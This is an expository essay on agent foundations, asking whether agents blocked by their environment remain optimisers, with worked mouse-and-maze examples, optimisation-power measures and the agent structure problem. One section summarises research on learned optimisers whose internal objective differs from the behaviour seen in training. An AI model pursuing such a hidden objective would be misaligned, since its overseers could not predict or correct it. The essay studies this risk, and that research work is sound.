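# Environmental constraints that stop agents reaching their goals, and whether such agents are still optimisers

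## How an environment can keep an agent from its goal

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that receives observations and selects actions, and its environment is everything outside it. Agents generally fail either because they choose badly or because their environment prevents success even when they choose as well as anything in their position could. For example, an agent may run out of fuel, find a door that won't open, be unable to observe a crucial fact, or face an opponent who undoes each move. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it has observed. An environmental constraint is a feature of the environment that reduces or eliminates what any policy available to the agent could achieve.

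Constraints of this sort affect an agent's performance, and they also raise the question of whether an agent that cannot succeed in its environment still counts as an optimiser. An optimiser is, roughly, a system that pushes the world towards states that rank higher by some goal. A chess program that wins its games fits this description, but the same program would have no such effect in a game that nobody can win. The question belongs to agent foundations, the field that tries to state mathematically what agents are and how they work, and which draws on economics, control theory and learning theory.

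### The loop of observation, action and result

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard picture of how an agent and its environment interact. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the state of the world and selects an action, which partly determines the next state. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes the same interaction with fewer assumptions. It defines an agent as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment as a function from the history so far to a probability distribution over observations. These definitions don't require an agent to have a goal or to be good at reaching one.

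The textbook rule is that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to its environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton, and a dead motor is an environmental constraint rather than a poor choice by the agent. If the boundary were drawn at the robot's casing, the dead motor would be a failure of the agent instead. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that even the optimal policy depends on which one is chosen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) goes further, since real agents are physical systems inside the world they act on. A sharp boundary between agent and environment is therefore a simplification, though a useful one.

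*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse at the centre of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal chance. In a longer version, the mouse can smell the direction of the cheese. Combining the two versions gives a mouse that smells which side the cheese is on and then moves once, left or right. It has four fixed policies: follow the smell, flee the smell, always go left, and always go right. Every other policy is a random mixture of these. Following the smell gets the cheese every time, fleeing it never does, and the two policies that ignore the smell succeed half the time. A constraint can lower the best of these success rates, narrow the differences between them, or both.

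The mouse's goal is a ranking of world states with two levels, cheese above no cheese. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines goals this way, as a desired world state or a set of them. Other goals need more levels, and when outcomes are uncertain they also need numbers. Alex Altair, who leads the agent-foundations research group Dovetail, explains why on the *Values* page of the group's wiki. Suppose going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one, with equal probability. Ranking the outcomes as good, neutral and bad does not settle which way to go. If the neutral outcome is worth 0, the good one 3 and the bad one −1, going right averages 1 and is the better choice. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one −3, going right averages −1 and is the worse choice, though the ranking is the same. A utility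 function supplies these numbers, so an agent can compare actions by their expected utility, the average weighted by probability. Altair adds that a system can move towards higher-ranked states without containing any representation of the ranking, and much of the argument about optimisers starts from this point.

### Unsuccessful agents

In Dovetail's *Unsuccessful agents*, Altair lists four ways an environment can defeat an agent. The agent may have no input or output at all. It may observe and act a great deal but be unable to observe what matters to its values. Its possible models may be too limited to approximate the world around it. Or the environment may be adversarial, working out what the agent is trying to achieve and bringing about the opposite. Altair writes that a real implementation of a utility-maximising algorithm would still be an agent in any of these situations, and that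 formal definitions should detect it as one. He explains in Dovetail's *Ideal agent* that by a utility maximiser he means an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, not just a pattern of choices that looks like maximising.

This is the position of one researcher, Altair, who asks readers in *About this wiki* to take the wiki's statements about agents and optimisation as opinion. He grants that "unsuccessful agent" would sound like a contradiction to some researchers, who define agents by their behaviour. The page on unsuccessful agents also gives little argument for its claims. The closest he comes to an argument is in Dovetail's *Agent*, where he says he wants to capture systems that strongly optimise the world and would do so in any of a wide variety of environments. If so, failure in one environment is little reason to deny that a system is an agent. *Universal Intelligence*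 (2007) similarly defines intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

Altair says that the blocked system is still an agent, but not that it is still optimising, and by his own definition it can't be. In Dovetail's *Optimization*, an optimising system is one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, and a system stuck at the bottom has no such trajectory. This is why he describes the unsuccessful agent as an edge case in the otherwise robust generalisation that agents are a type of optimiser.

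Abel and colleagues question whether a constrained system is always still an agent. They define empowerment as how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, and plasticity as how far its observations influence its actions. They speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if it has some of both. They also prove that certain environments force one of these quantities to zero for every agent. For example, even the most capable agent has no empowerment if nothing it does affects what it observes. On this criterion, a utility maximiser stops being an agent when someone seals it in a box, even though its code hasn't changed. Altair's blind agent would still count as an agent, since it has plenty of observations and actions. Abel and colleagues may disagree less than it seems with someone who still calls the boxed program an agent, because they let a researcher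 measure plasticity over a whole set of environments, and over a wide enough set the program would have some again. They leave the full analysis of the criterion for later.

### Where constraints act on the loop

Altair's four cases are only examples. They omit scarcity, for instance, and the agent that sees everything but lacks the one action it needs. Chin and colleagues, who study how people and groups lose control of outcomes they care about, come closer to a classification. They distinguish failures of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and add a lack of what control theorists call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise. Bad decision-making mostly comes from the agent itself, but the environment can cause all the other failures. Tracing the control loop gives five places where an environment can do damage.

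An environment can keep an agent from its goal by limiting the resources it needs to act. The textbook's recycling robot collects empty cans on battery power. It finds more cans by searching than by waiting, but searching drains the battery. If the battery runs out, the robot has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3, compared with +1 for each can it collects. Scarcity often leaves an agent with fewer actions to choose from later. Abel and colleagues observe that a car with a full tank can bring about more outcomes than one with an empty tank, and that a poker player with more chips has more bets to choose from. The mouse would face this constraint if it didn't have the strength to reach the cheese, or if it had enough to reach the cheese but not to stop and sniff first.

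An action the agent needs may be unavailable from the start. If a wall blocks the left-hand passage, the mouse can smell the cheese as well as before but can't reach it on the days when it lies to the left. A missing action is a constraint only if a good policy would have used it. The recycling robot can't recharge while its battery is high, but it loses nothing because recharging then would always be foolish. It would be worse off if it couldn't recharge when its battery was low.

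An environment can also keep an agent from its goal by limiting what it can observe. If the mouse's nose is blocked and nothing else changes, the cheese is still there and both passages are open, but the mouse can only guess which one to take. This is a simple case of Altair's blind agent, since the mouse's ability to act is unchanged.

An agent can observe enough to reach its goal and still fail because it misinterprets what it observes. In Dovetail's *World model*, Altair describes an agent as using a world model to predict the outcomes of actions it might take. Suppose that a draught always carries the smell of the cheese to the opposite side, and that the mouse can only suppose that cheese lies where the smell comes from. The mouse walks the wrong way every time, even though the smell is perfectly informative. A mouse that could conceive of draughts would find the cheese. This constraint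 is a little hard to group with the others because it depends on the match between a particular agent and a particular world. It counts as environmental only if we treat the agent's limits as fixed.

Finally, the environment may respond to what the agent does. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agent and environment as players in a game, in which the agent controls only its own actions and has to anticipate the environment's responses. Most environments respond without regard to the agent's goal. But an experimenter could watch which way the mouse sets off and move the cheese to the other side before the mouse arrives. The mouse would then never eat, even though the smell was accurate, the passages were open, and the mouse was strong and had a sound model of smells.

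An environment can impose several of these constraints at once. Altair's agent without input or output, for example, can neither observe nor act, like a mouse in a sealed box.

### Goals out of reach and goals missed

To judge whether an environment kept an agent from its goal, we need to know what was achievable there. MacDermott and colleagues define the set of attainable expected utilities, which contains every average result that some policy would produce in the given environment. The highest value in that set is the most any agent there could expect. Similarly, for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't, *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines the optimal agent as the policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal.

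Write q for that highest probability and p for the probability that the actual agent reaches the goal. Its shortfall from certain success then splits in two:

1 − p = (1 − q) + (q − p)

Let q be the probability that the best possible policy reaches the goal, and p the probability that the agent does. The agent's shortfall, 1 − p, is the sum of 1 − q, which no policy could have avoided, and q − p, which a better policy would have recovered. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the environment accounts for 0.4 of the shortfall and the agent for 0.1. The goal is out of reach when q is zero, and the agent is pursuing it poorly when p is below q. A single failure doesn't establish either, since even the best policy fails four times in ten when q is 0.6.

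The value of q depends on which policies one admits. As the textbook chapter remarks, a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The cube has a solution, so the person seems simply to have missed a reachable goal if one admits every policy. But the solved cube may be unreachable if one admits only the policies that this person has the memory and patience to carry out. Abel and colleagues point to the same dependence in empowerment, which falls when one restricts the agents' actions, computing power or memory. A claim that a goal is impossible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for which agents.

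Even when the top outcome in an agent's ranking is impossible, the agent can also do better or worse among the outcomes below it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports tests of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer's screen as a person would. One task was to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. YouTube dates from 2005, so no policy could succeed. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the videos by upload date and kept scrolling without ever recognising that the task was infeasible. It lost nothing by scrolling if the goal was only to find the video. But if whoever set the task would rather be told that no such video exists than have the agent scroll endlessly, the agent missed a better outcome that it could have reached.

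If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, an agent kept from its goal cannot do better or worse, so its results give no evidence of what it was after. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. They consider a mouse in a maze with the cheese removed, where wandering at random does exactly as well as searching. A stone that craved cheese would pose the same puzzle, because it cannot move. Their last variant replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. The mouse is now certain to reach the goal, but an observer still cannot tell whether it was trying to. In all three cases, nothing the agent can do affects the result.

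### Four views of what makes an optimiser

Altair says that researchers agree on neither a formal nor an intuitive definition of optimisation. Most definitions fit one of four views, which differ on whether a blocked agent is an optimiser. On the results view, an optimiser is anything that actually moves the world up a ranking of outcomes, which includes a ball rolling into a valley but excludes the mouse in the sealed box. On the structural view, an optimiser is a system with the right internal parts, such as a world model, a representation of values and a planner, whether or not it ever achieves anything. On the predictive view, a system is an optimiser to the extent that a goal predicts its choices better than chance does. MacDermott and colleagues turn this view into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). On the fourth view, optimising means doing the best one can, so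 a system is judged by how much of its own capability it uses for the goal, and a weak agent that uses all of its capability ranks above a strong one that uses only part.

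## The view that optimising means producing results

People care about optimisers mostly because of their effects on the world. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimise their environment strongly. A system that never altered anything would not pose this danger, whatever went on inside it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter make a similar argument about intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. They grant that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any objective, but say that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They therefore treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, without requiring any particular set of them.

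An observer can often judge results without understanding how a system produces them. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes an example from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through streets he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns. Results also come in degrees, so someone who defines optimising by results can describe how strongly a system optimises as well as whether it does.

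### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over what would happen without any optimisation. One finds the probability, under the baseline, of an outcome at least as good as the one that actually occurred, and converts it into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

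*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one chance in a million.

The mouse from the previous section would find the cheese half the time by moving at random. If it reaches the cheese, it scores −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. If it misses, it scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as missing.

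A mouse that moves at random also scores 1 bit on the days when it finds the cheese. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with luck by averaging the score over an action's possible outcomes. The mouse that follows the smell averages 1 bit and the random mouse averages half a bit. An average therefore has to be compared with the baseline's own average, which isn't zero.

Obstacles can raise or lower this score. In a larger maze, where random movement finds the cheese only one time in sixteen, the mouse scores 4 bits for reaching it. But if an obstacle makes the cheese impossible to reach, as in the sealed box, the only possible outcome has probability 1 and the mouse scores zero, as a pebble in the box would. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how the calculation should change when the domain rules out some desirable situations. The commenter's examples were games ranging from fair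 roulette, which intelligence can't influence, through blackjack to chess and Go.

When there are more than two outcomes, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose there are eight ranked outcomes, a wall makes the best six unreachable, and the agent gets the seventh. Seven of the eight outcomes are at least as good as the agent's, so if the baseline counts all eight equally, the agent scores −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits. If the baseline is random action with the wall in place, only the last two outcomes can occur, and the agent scores 1 bit if they are equally likely. Yudkowsky's post supports both calculations, since he describes the baseline first as a count over the space of outcomes and later as the probabilities that would hold without optimisation.

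The second baseline seems fairer to a blocked agent because it doesn't penalise it for the wall, but it requires specifying what would have happened by default. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* give the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the baseline ignores this difference, a person's score can depend largely on where they are. If it accounts for the difference, getting the taco in the desert counts for more bits, but one commenter thinks that finding the correct default distribution is then basically the whole problem.

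*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests measuring an agent against a reference agent, perhaps one that never interferes with its environment. This still leaves open when to measure. If a mouse has to walk away from the cheese to get round a wall, its position gets worse before it gets better. A rule that each state must be no worse than the one before would exclude the detour, while measuring at the end would count it as a success. Some agents may look blocked only because they were measured too early.

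### Convergence despite obstacles

Alex Flint's definition of optimisation in *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses no baseline. It applies to a whole physical system, including both the agent and whatever it acts on. The system is optimising if it tends to reach a small set of target configurations, moves towards them from anywhere in a larger set called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards them when something disturbs it on the way.

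One of Flint's examples is a ball in a valley. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. If someone nudges the ball as it rolls, it still ends up at the bottom, so Flint counts the ball and the valley together as an optimising system, though a weak one. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops against it. Flint then adds a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom and can lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, so he counts it as a stronger case of optimisation.

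On this definition, an obstacle is either a perturbation that the system overcomes or something that puts the system outside its basin. Flint says that a system pushed beyond the edge of its basin "dies". The definition has no category for a system that is still optimising but making no progress. If the barrier is too high for the robot, then the ball, valley and robot no longer form an optimising system with the bottom as its target, even if the robot is still pushing just as hard. Flint might decline to say whether the robot on its own is still an optimiser, because he thinks we should ask about whole systems and warns that questions about whether some part is an optimiser don't always have answers.

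Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its heater can keep the room at most 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 10 °C outside, the room reaches 20 °C, and if someone opens a window for a few minutes, the room cools and then recovers. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater runs continuously and the room settles at 10 °C. Under the definition, with 20 °C as the target, the room and heater are now outside the basin and are no longer an optimising system.

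Yudkowsky's measure leads to a different conclusion about the cold room. If the baseline is a heater that switches on and off at random, the room is very unlikely to get as warm as 10 °C, so the thermostat scores many bits. It missed its target but came as close as the heater allows. Two definitions based on results can therefore disagree about the same blocked system, because Yudkowsky's counts partial success, while Flint's requires the system to reach its target.

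Flint's verdict also depends on how long one waits. Flint recognises that every power source eventually runs out, and suggests that one could fix a time T and ask whether the system tends towards its target up to then. If the cold lasts one night and the room is back at 20 °C by noon, the thermostat has left its basin when T is midnight, but has recovered from a perturbation when T is noon the next day.

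### Results without optimisation

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticises definitions under which a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than if the system were absent or behaving at random. A bottle cap fits such definitions because it keeps water in much more reliably than no cap would. Suppose an open bottle in a rucksack would keep its water on one day in a thousand. A capped bottle that keeps its water for the day then scores about 10 bits, ten times the mouse's score for finding the cheese. But Filan says the cap is just a rigid object designed by an optimiser that wanted the water to stay inside.

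Yudkowsky's account excludes the cap by requiring that the system have no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap. Filan accepts that this condition works for the cap, but he is uneasy about it because a system might be easy to predict from its source code and still be optimising. His second example is his own liver, which isn't easy to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, but it would be odd to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

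Flint has a more direct answer to the bottle cap. The set of configurations with the water inside the bottle is both the basin and the target, so the system isn't moving from a larger set towards a smaller one. A water molecule moved outside the bottle also has no tendency to go back in. This seems to me a good answer, but it means counting the ball in the valley as an optimising system. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts the same consequence, and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents. The definition still handles blocked agents awkwardly, because it counts a freely rolling ball as an optimising system but not a robot struggling with a barrier.

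Comparing a system with its absence can also fail to identify real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan played badly or vanished, Shin would take over and do even better. Filan's presence therefore lowers his side's chance of winning, but he plainly isn't optimising to lose. One commenter replies that he falls short on the goal of his side winning but still optimises strongly for a different goal, winning by himself. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent.

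This reply raises the problem of which goal to use when scoring the results. For any outcome, one can invent a ranking that puts it on top. Under such a ranking, a mouse stuck in a sealed box is a perfect optimiser for being stuck there, and it scores 3 bits if the ranking covers eight equally likely outcomes. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* doesn't regard such trivial targets as a serious threat, but says a good definition has to deal with them. One remedy is to allow only goals that are simple to describe, though this can fail when the environment deceives the agent.

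The same comment on Filan's Go example describes Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. Everyone has told her, with plenty of evidence, that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it actually destroys paintings. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly. Anyone who judges her by results would conclude that she has the simple goal of destroying paintings. The commenter proposes considering all the worlds Alice could be in, given what she has seen. In most worlds with that much evidence, the button creates paintings, and pressing it has the result she wants. But this approach requires deciding how likely each world is. The probabilities could be the same for every agent, or they could be Alice's own, which someone would have to extract from her somehow.

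### Scoring an agent across many environments

Defenders of the results view can make the same argument about any agent that fails in one place. A commenter on Filan's bottle-cap post imagines a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on its bottle. In an ordinary kitchen it would do no better than a plain cap, but it would stay on in a far wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. A review published beneath Flint's essay likewise objects that his definition leaves out learning. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

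Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence turns this idea into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, represented only by its policy, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment μ has a built-in goal because it determines when the agent receives reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations of what they observe.

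A toy version with three mazes shows how failure in one environment affects the sum. Finding the cheese is worth 1, and the weights are 1/2 for the open maze, 1/4 for a maze with the left passage walled off, and 1/8 for the sealed box. The mouse that follows the smell always succeeds in the open maze, succeeds half the time in the walled one, and never succeeds in the box, so it scores 1/2 + 1/8 + 0 = 0.625. A mouse that moves at random succeeds half the time in the open maze and a quarter of the time in the walled one, so it scores 0.3125. The box adds nothing to either score, so it can't affect the comparison. An environment that gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did would also leave the comparison unchanged.

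Legg and Hutter also want to allow for sensible choices that turn out badly. In their example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" each time. Saying yes wins the note, and after a dozen rounds any intelligent player would keep saying yes. But if the player says yes in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots them. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an agent need not succeed in every situation, so long as it takes the actions most likely to succeed. In their sum, games where yes keeps paying should outweigh games with a hidden exception, since the exception takes extra bits to describe.

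Scored this way, the mouse in the sealed box remains as good an optimiser as before, because the score belongs to its policy and doesn't change when the mouse is shut in. Altair would similarly say that the mouse remains an agent. But the score now depends mainly on what the mouse would achieve in environments it isn't in. Someone watching the box can't measure that, although one attraction of the results view was that observers could judge a system by what it did.

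The formula also can't be computed exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), call it only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. But the informal idea behind it has lasted well. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks Legg and Hutter's definition among the closest to a consensus definition of intelligence for humans and machines.

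### How much each environment counts

A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on each environment's complexity, which in turn depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that this hardly matters, because switching machines changes complexity by at most a constant. That is enough for predicting a sequence, where a different machine adds only a limited number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nothing similar holds for agents that act.

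Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment, favouring simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure if both use the same reference machine. But suppose an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on that environment, AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

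The same reversal can happen with the mouse. In the previous section's maze, a draught always carried the smell of the cheese to the opposite side. If that maze gets weight 0.9 and all other environments share the remaining 0.1, a mouse that flees the smell scores at least 0.9 and one that follows it scores at most 0.1, even though neither mouse has changed its behaviour.

Leike and Hutter prove that any policy a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the highest score available if the environments are weighted to favour it. For doing nothing, enough weight must go on environments that behave normally until the agent acts and then give zero reward forever. If AIXI's own beliefs are weighted this way to favour a particular policy, it never deviates from that policy as long as it expects a little reward from following it, so it never finds out whether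 deviating would really end its rewards. By choosing a bad enough policy, Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's score under the original weights as close as they like to the minimum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One could object that these weightings are rigged. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to choose a natural one. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program. This is a weak requirement. If the threatened agent is to obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine, a point Leike repeats in his thesis, *Nonparametric General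 Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter show that when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever earn different rewards in the same environment, their choices must differ at some point. One environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's choice at that point and none after the second's, and another does the reverse.

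The score is better defined if someone chooses the environments for a purpose, such as the mazes that an experimenter intends to build. Failure in one maze then counts against the mouse in proportion to how often the experimenter will use that maze. Another experimenter, who mostly builds mazes with misleading draughts, could rank the same mice in the opposite order.

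## The view that optimising is a matter of internal structure

Under the structural view, whether a sealed mouse is an optimiser depends on how it works, whereas a defender of the results view can count it as one only by considering what it would do elsewhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it physically runs, not on its behaviour.

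A planning program is an optimiser on this definition. So is the learning algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches for parameters that improve the network's score. The trained network usually isn't one. Filan's bottle cap isn't one either, because its designer did the searching. A simple thermostat doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, whatever the weather. The Go player in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* is an optimiser because he searches through possible moves, whether or not the search affects the result. Filan takes a similar view of agency, which he calls "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

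Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) proposes a structure with three parts. A world model starts uninformed and updates from observations. A planner finds candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values determines which outcome the system prefers. Altair calls a system with these parts an agent and uses "optimisation" only for effects on the world. The learning algorithm above is an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it can be an agent under Altair's only if it has a world model.

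Suppose someone seals a utility-maximising program in a box by cutting all its cables, which changes what the program achieves. If it goes on comparing plans, it is still an optimiser by Hubinger's definition, which doesn't require the plans to work, and still an agent on Altair's account.

A program that waits for an observation before it starts planning is harder to classify. If its cables are cut, it will wait forever without searching, and Hubinger's definition requires an optimiser to be searching. Altair's account has a different problem, because Dovetail lists input and output channels among the parts of an agent and calls every part essential. One could reply that a severed cable is still a channel, or that the program keeps most of its agent structure, since Dovetail allows structure to come in degrees. *Decomposing agency* also lists the ability to act as a feature of an agent,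 and gives the example of having hands and legs to make tea. A structural view settles whether a blocked agent is still an optimiser only if its list of parts excludes anything the environment can take away.

### Why look inside

Hubinger explains the choice of definition in an interview on AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast on AI-safety research. Two models can behave identically during training even though one searches for ways to achieve an objective and the other follows heuristics. They may then behave very differently in new situations, which Hubinger thinks is the danger.

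His example is a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. It then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, go to the end, or go to the arrow. We can't tell from its behaviour in training whether its objective was the end or the arrow, because the two were always in the same place.

Filan objects that training selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger replies that when several models behave equally well in training, which one training produces depends on the learning process's inductive biases, its tendency to favour some internal arrangements over others. To work out whether training is likely to produce an optimiser, we need to know what an optimiser looks like inside and how simple it is.

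An obstructive environment creates the same difficulty as the small mazes because it makes different systems behave alike. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system's search uses from its behavioural objective, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it may be a trivial one, such as behaving like a brick. A blocked planner's behavioural objective can be just as trivial even when its search uses a substantial objective.

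Hubinger and colleagues want to identify systems that push towards a coherent objective. They treat search as the structure to look for because they assume it is enough to produce this behaviour, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

### Packed glass

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions such as fragility, which is the disposition to break when struck. Mark Johnston's example is a glass with packing inside that keeps it from breaking, though the glass is still fragile. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which would undergo a chain reaction if boron rods weren't absorbing the radiation. Philosophers call such a disposition masked, because something outside the object prevents its effect without changing the object.

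Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares masked dispositions with goals that a system fails to reach. In one of his cases, a bird of prey keeps missing its prey because they cast confusing shadows. He suggests that the shadows mask the bird's goal-directedness just as the boron rods mask the uranium's disposition. The comparison also fits the program in the box, whose code has not changed.

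Some obstacles change the system itself. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant a conductor touches it. No current flows through the conductor, but the wire was live until then. Similarly, an operator might delete a planning program just as it is about to act. On the structural view, that program was an optimiser until the deletion, whereas the boxed program remains one.

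The packed glass doesn't by itself favour the structural view over the results view. Calling a glass fragile is a claim about what it would do without the packing, and a defender of the results view can likewise claim that the sealed mouse would find cheese if someone let it out. Tugby explains why such claims are hard to turn into a definition. Suppose we say that a system has a goal if it would reach that goal without obstacles. We could try to list every possible obstacle, but the list might never end. Or we could define an obstacle as anything that stops the system reaching the goal, but then even a pebble would meet the definition, because it too would succeed unless something made it fail.

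The structural view avoids this problem by identifying an optimiser from the parts it has now. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems have inner representations of their goals. He instead explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system, and that we can't reduce this power to claims about what the system would do. Hubinger and colleagues can accept his doubt about simple systems, since they don't count every system that reliably produces a result as an optimiser.

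The comparison with glass is weaker when a goal is impossible in every environment. A packed glass would break if someone removed the packing and struck it, but a program searching for a fraction whose square is exactly 2 can never succeed, because no such fraction exists. Tugby acknowledges that his account may not cover impossible goals. Hubinger's definition still covers the program, because it is searching.

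### The agent structure problem

The structural view would be easier to apply if behaviour could reveal structure. The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question within agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) asks for a proof that any system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. He does not accept a proof showing only that the system behaves as if it had them.

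Altair turns the question into a filter on policies. The first step is to choose a class of environments varied enough that simple tricks don't work. If it contained only mazes without loops, a policy could always reach the end by following the left-hand wall. The next step is to choose a class of policies that includes utility maximisers, approximations to them, and programs that work in quite different ways. Every policy then runs in every environment for T steps and receives an overall performance score. The filter keeps the policies that score within some margin ε of the ideal.

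Some of the survivors may be look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations. A table can copy any policy over a fixed period, but its size grows very quickly with the length of that period. If each observation is one of two symbols, there are about a million possible sequences after 20 steps and about a billion after 30. Altair therefore adds a limit L on the length of a policy's description, which excludes large tables but allows a program that produces the same actions from a compact rule.

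He then hopes to find a function f that gives the least agent structure a surviving policy π could have:

structure(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

Structure runs from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. The inequality would be true but useless if f were always 0. Ideally, f would approach 1 as the policies ran for longer, performed closer to the ideal, and had to fit within a smaller description length L, provided that L still left room for an agent. Altair acknowledges that this may not happen, because some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. He says the proposal is "still not a conjecture", because he has specified what kind of object each term stands for but hasn't defined most of them.

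Even a proof that successful policies have agent structure would be of little help with blocked agents, because it wouldn't imply that unsuccessful policies lack that structure. A planner that fails in a few environments might still pass, because its score covers the whole class. But if every environment in the class is a sealed box where no policy can succeed, a filter with a fixed pass mark above zero discards both the utility maximiser and a policy that does nothing. If the pass mark is instead the best score that any policy could achieve there, both pass, and f has to be 0.

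Dovetail's *Defining agents* suggests detecting optimisation as one way to start detecting agents, since successful agents are optimisers. This would miss the unsuccessful agents that Dovetail wants formal definitions to include. If someone proved a strong version of Altair's claim, the results view and the structural view would largely agree about systems that succeed across many environments, but they could still disagree about a system that never gets the chance to succeed.

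### A result for finite automata

A weaker link between success and structure has been proved for policies that run on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it to its next state. To turn it into a policy, we attach an action to each state and give it a string that encodes the goal, the starting position and the history so far. It then takes the action attached to the state it ends in.

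The proof uses a sequence of growing finite environments, each containing the one before. Each environment has a finite set of tasks, which includes all the tasks from the smaller environments. A task is a goal and a starting position. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all the tasks there. The policy's robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments grow.

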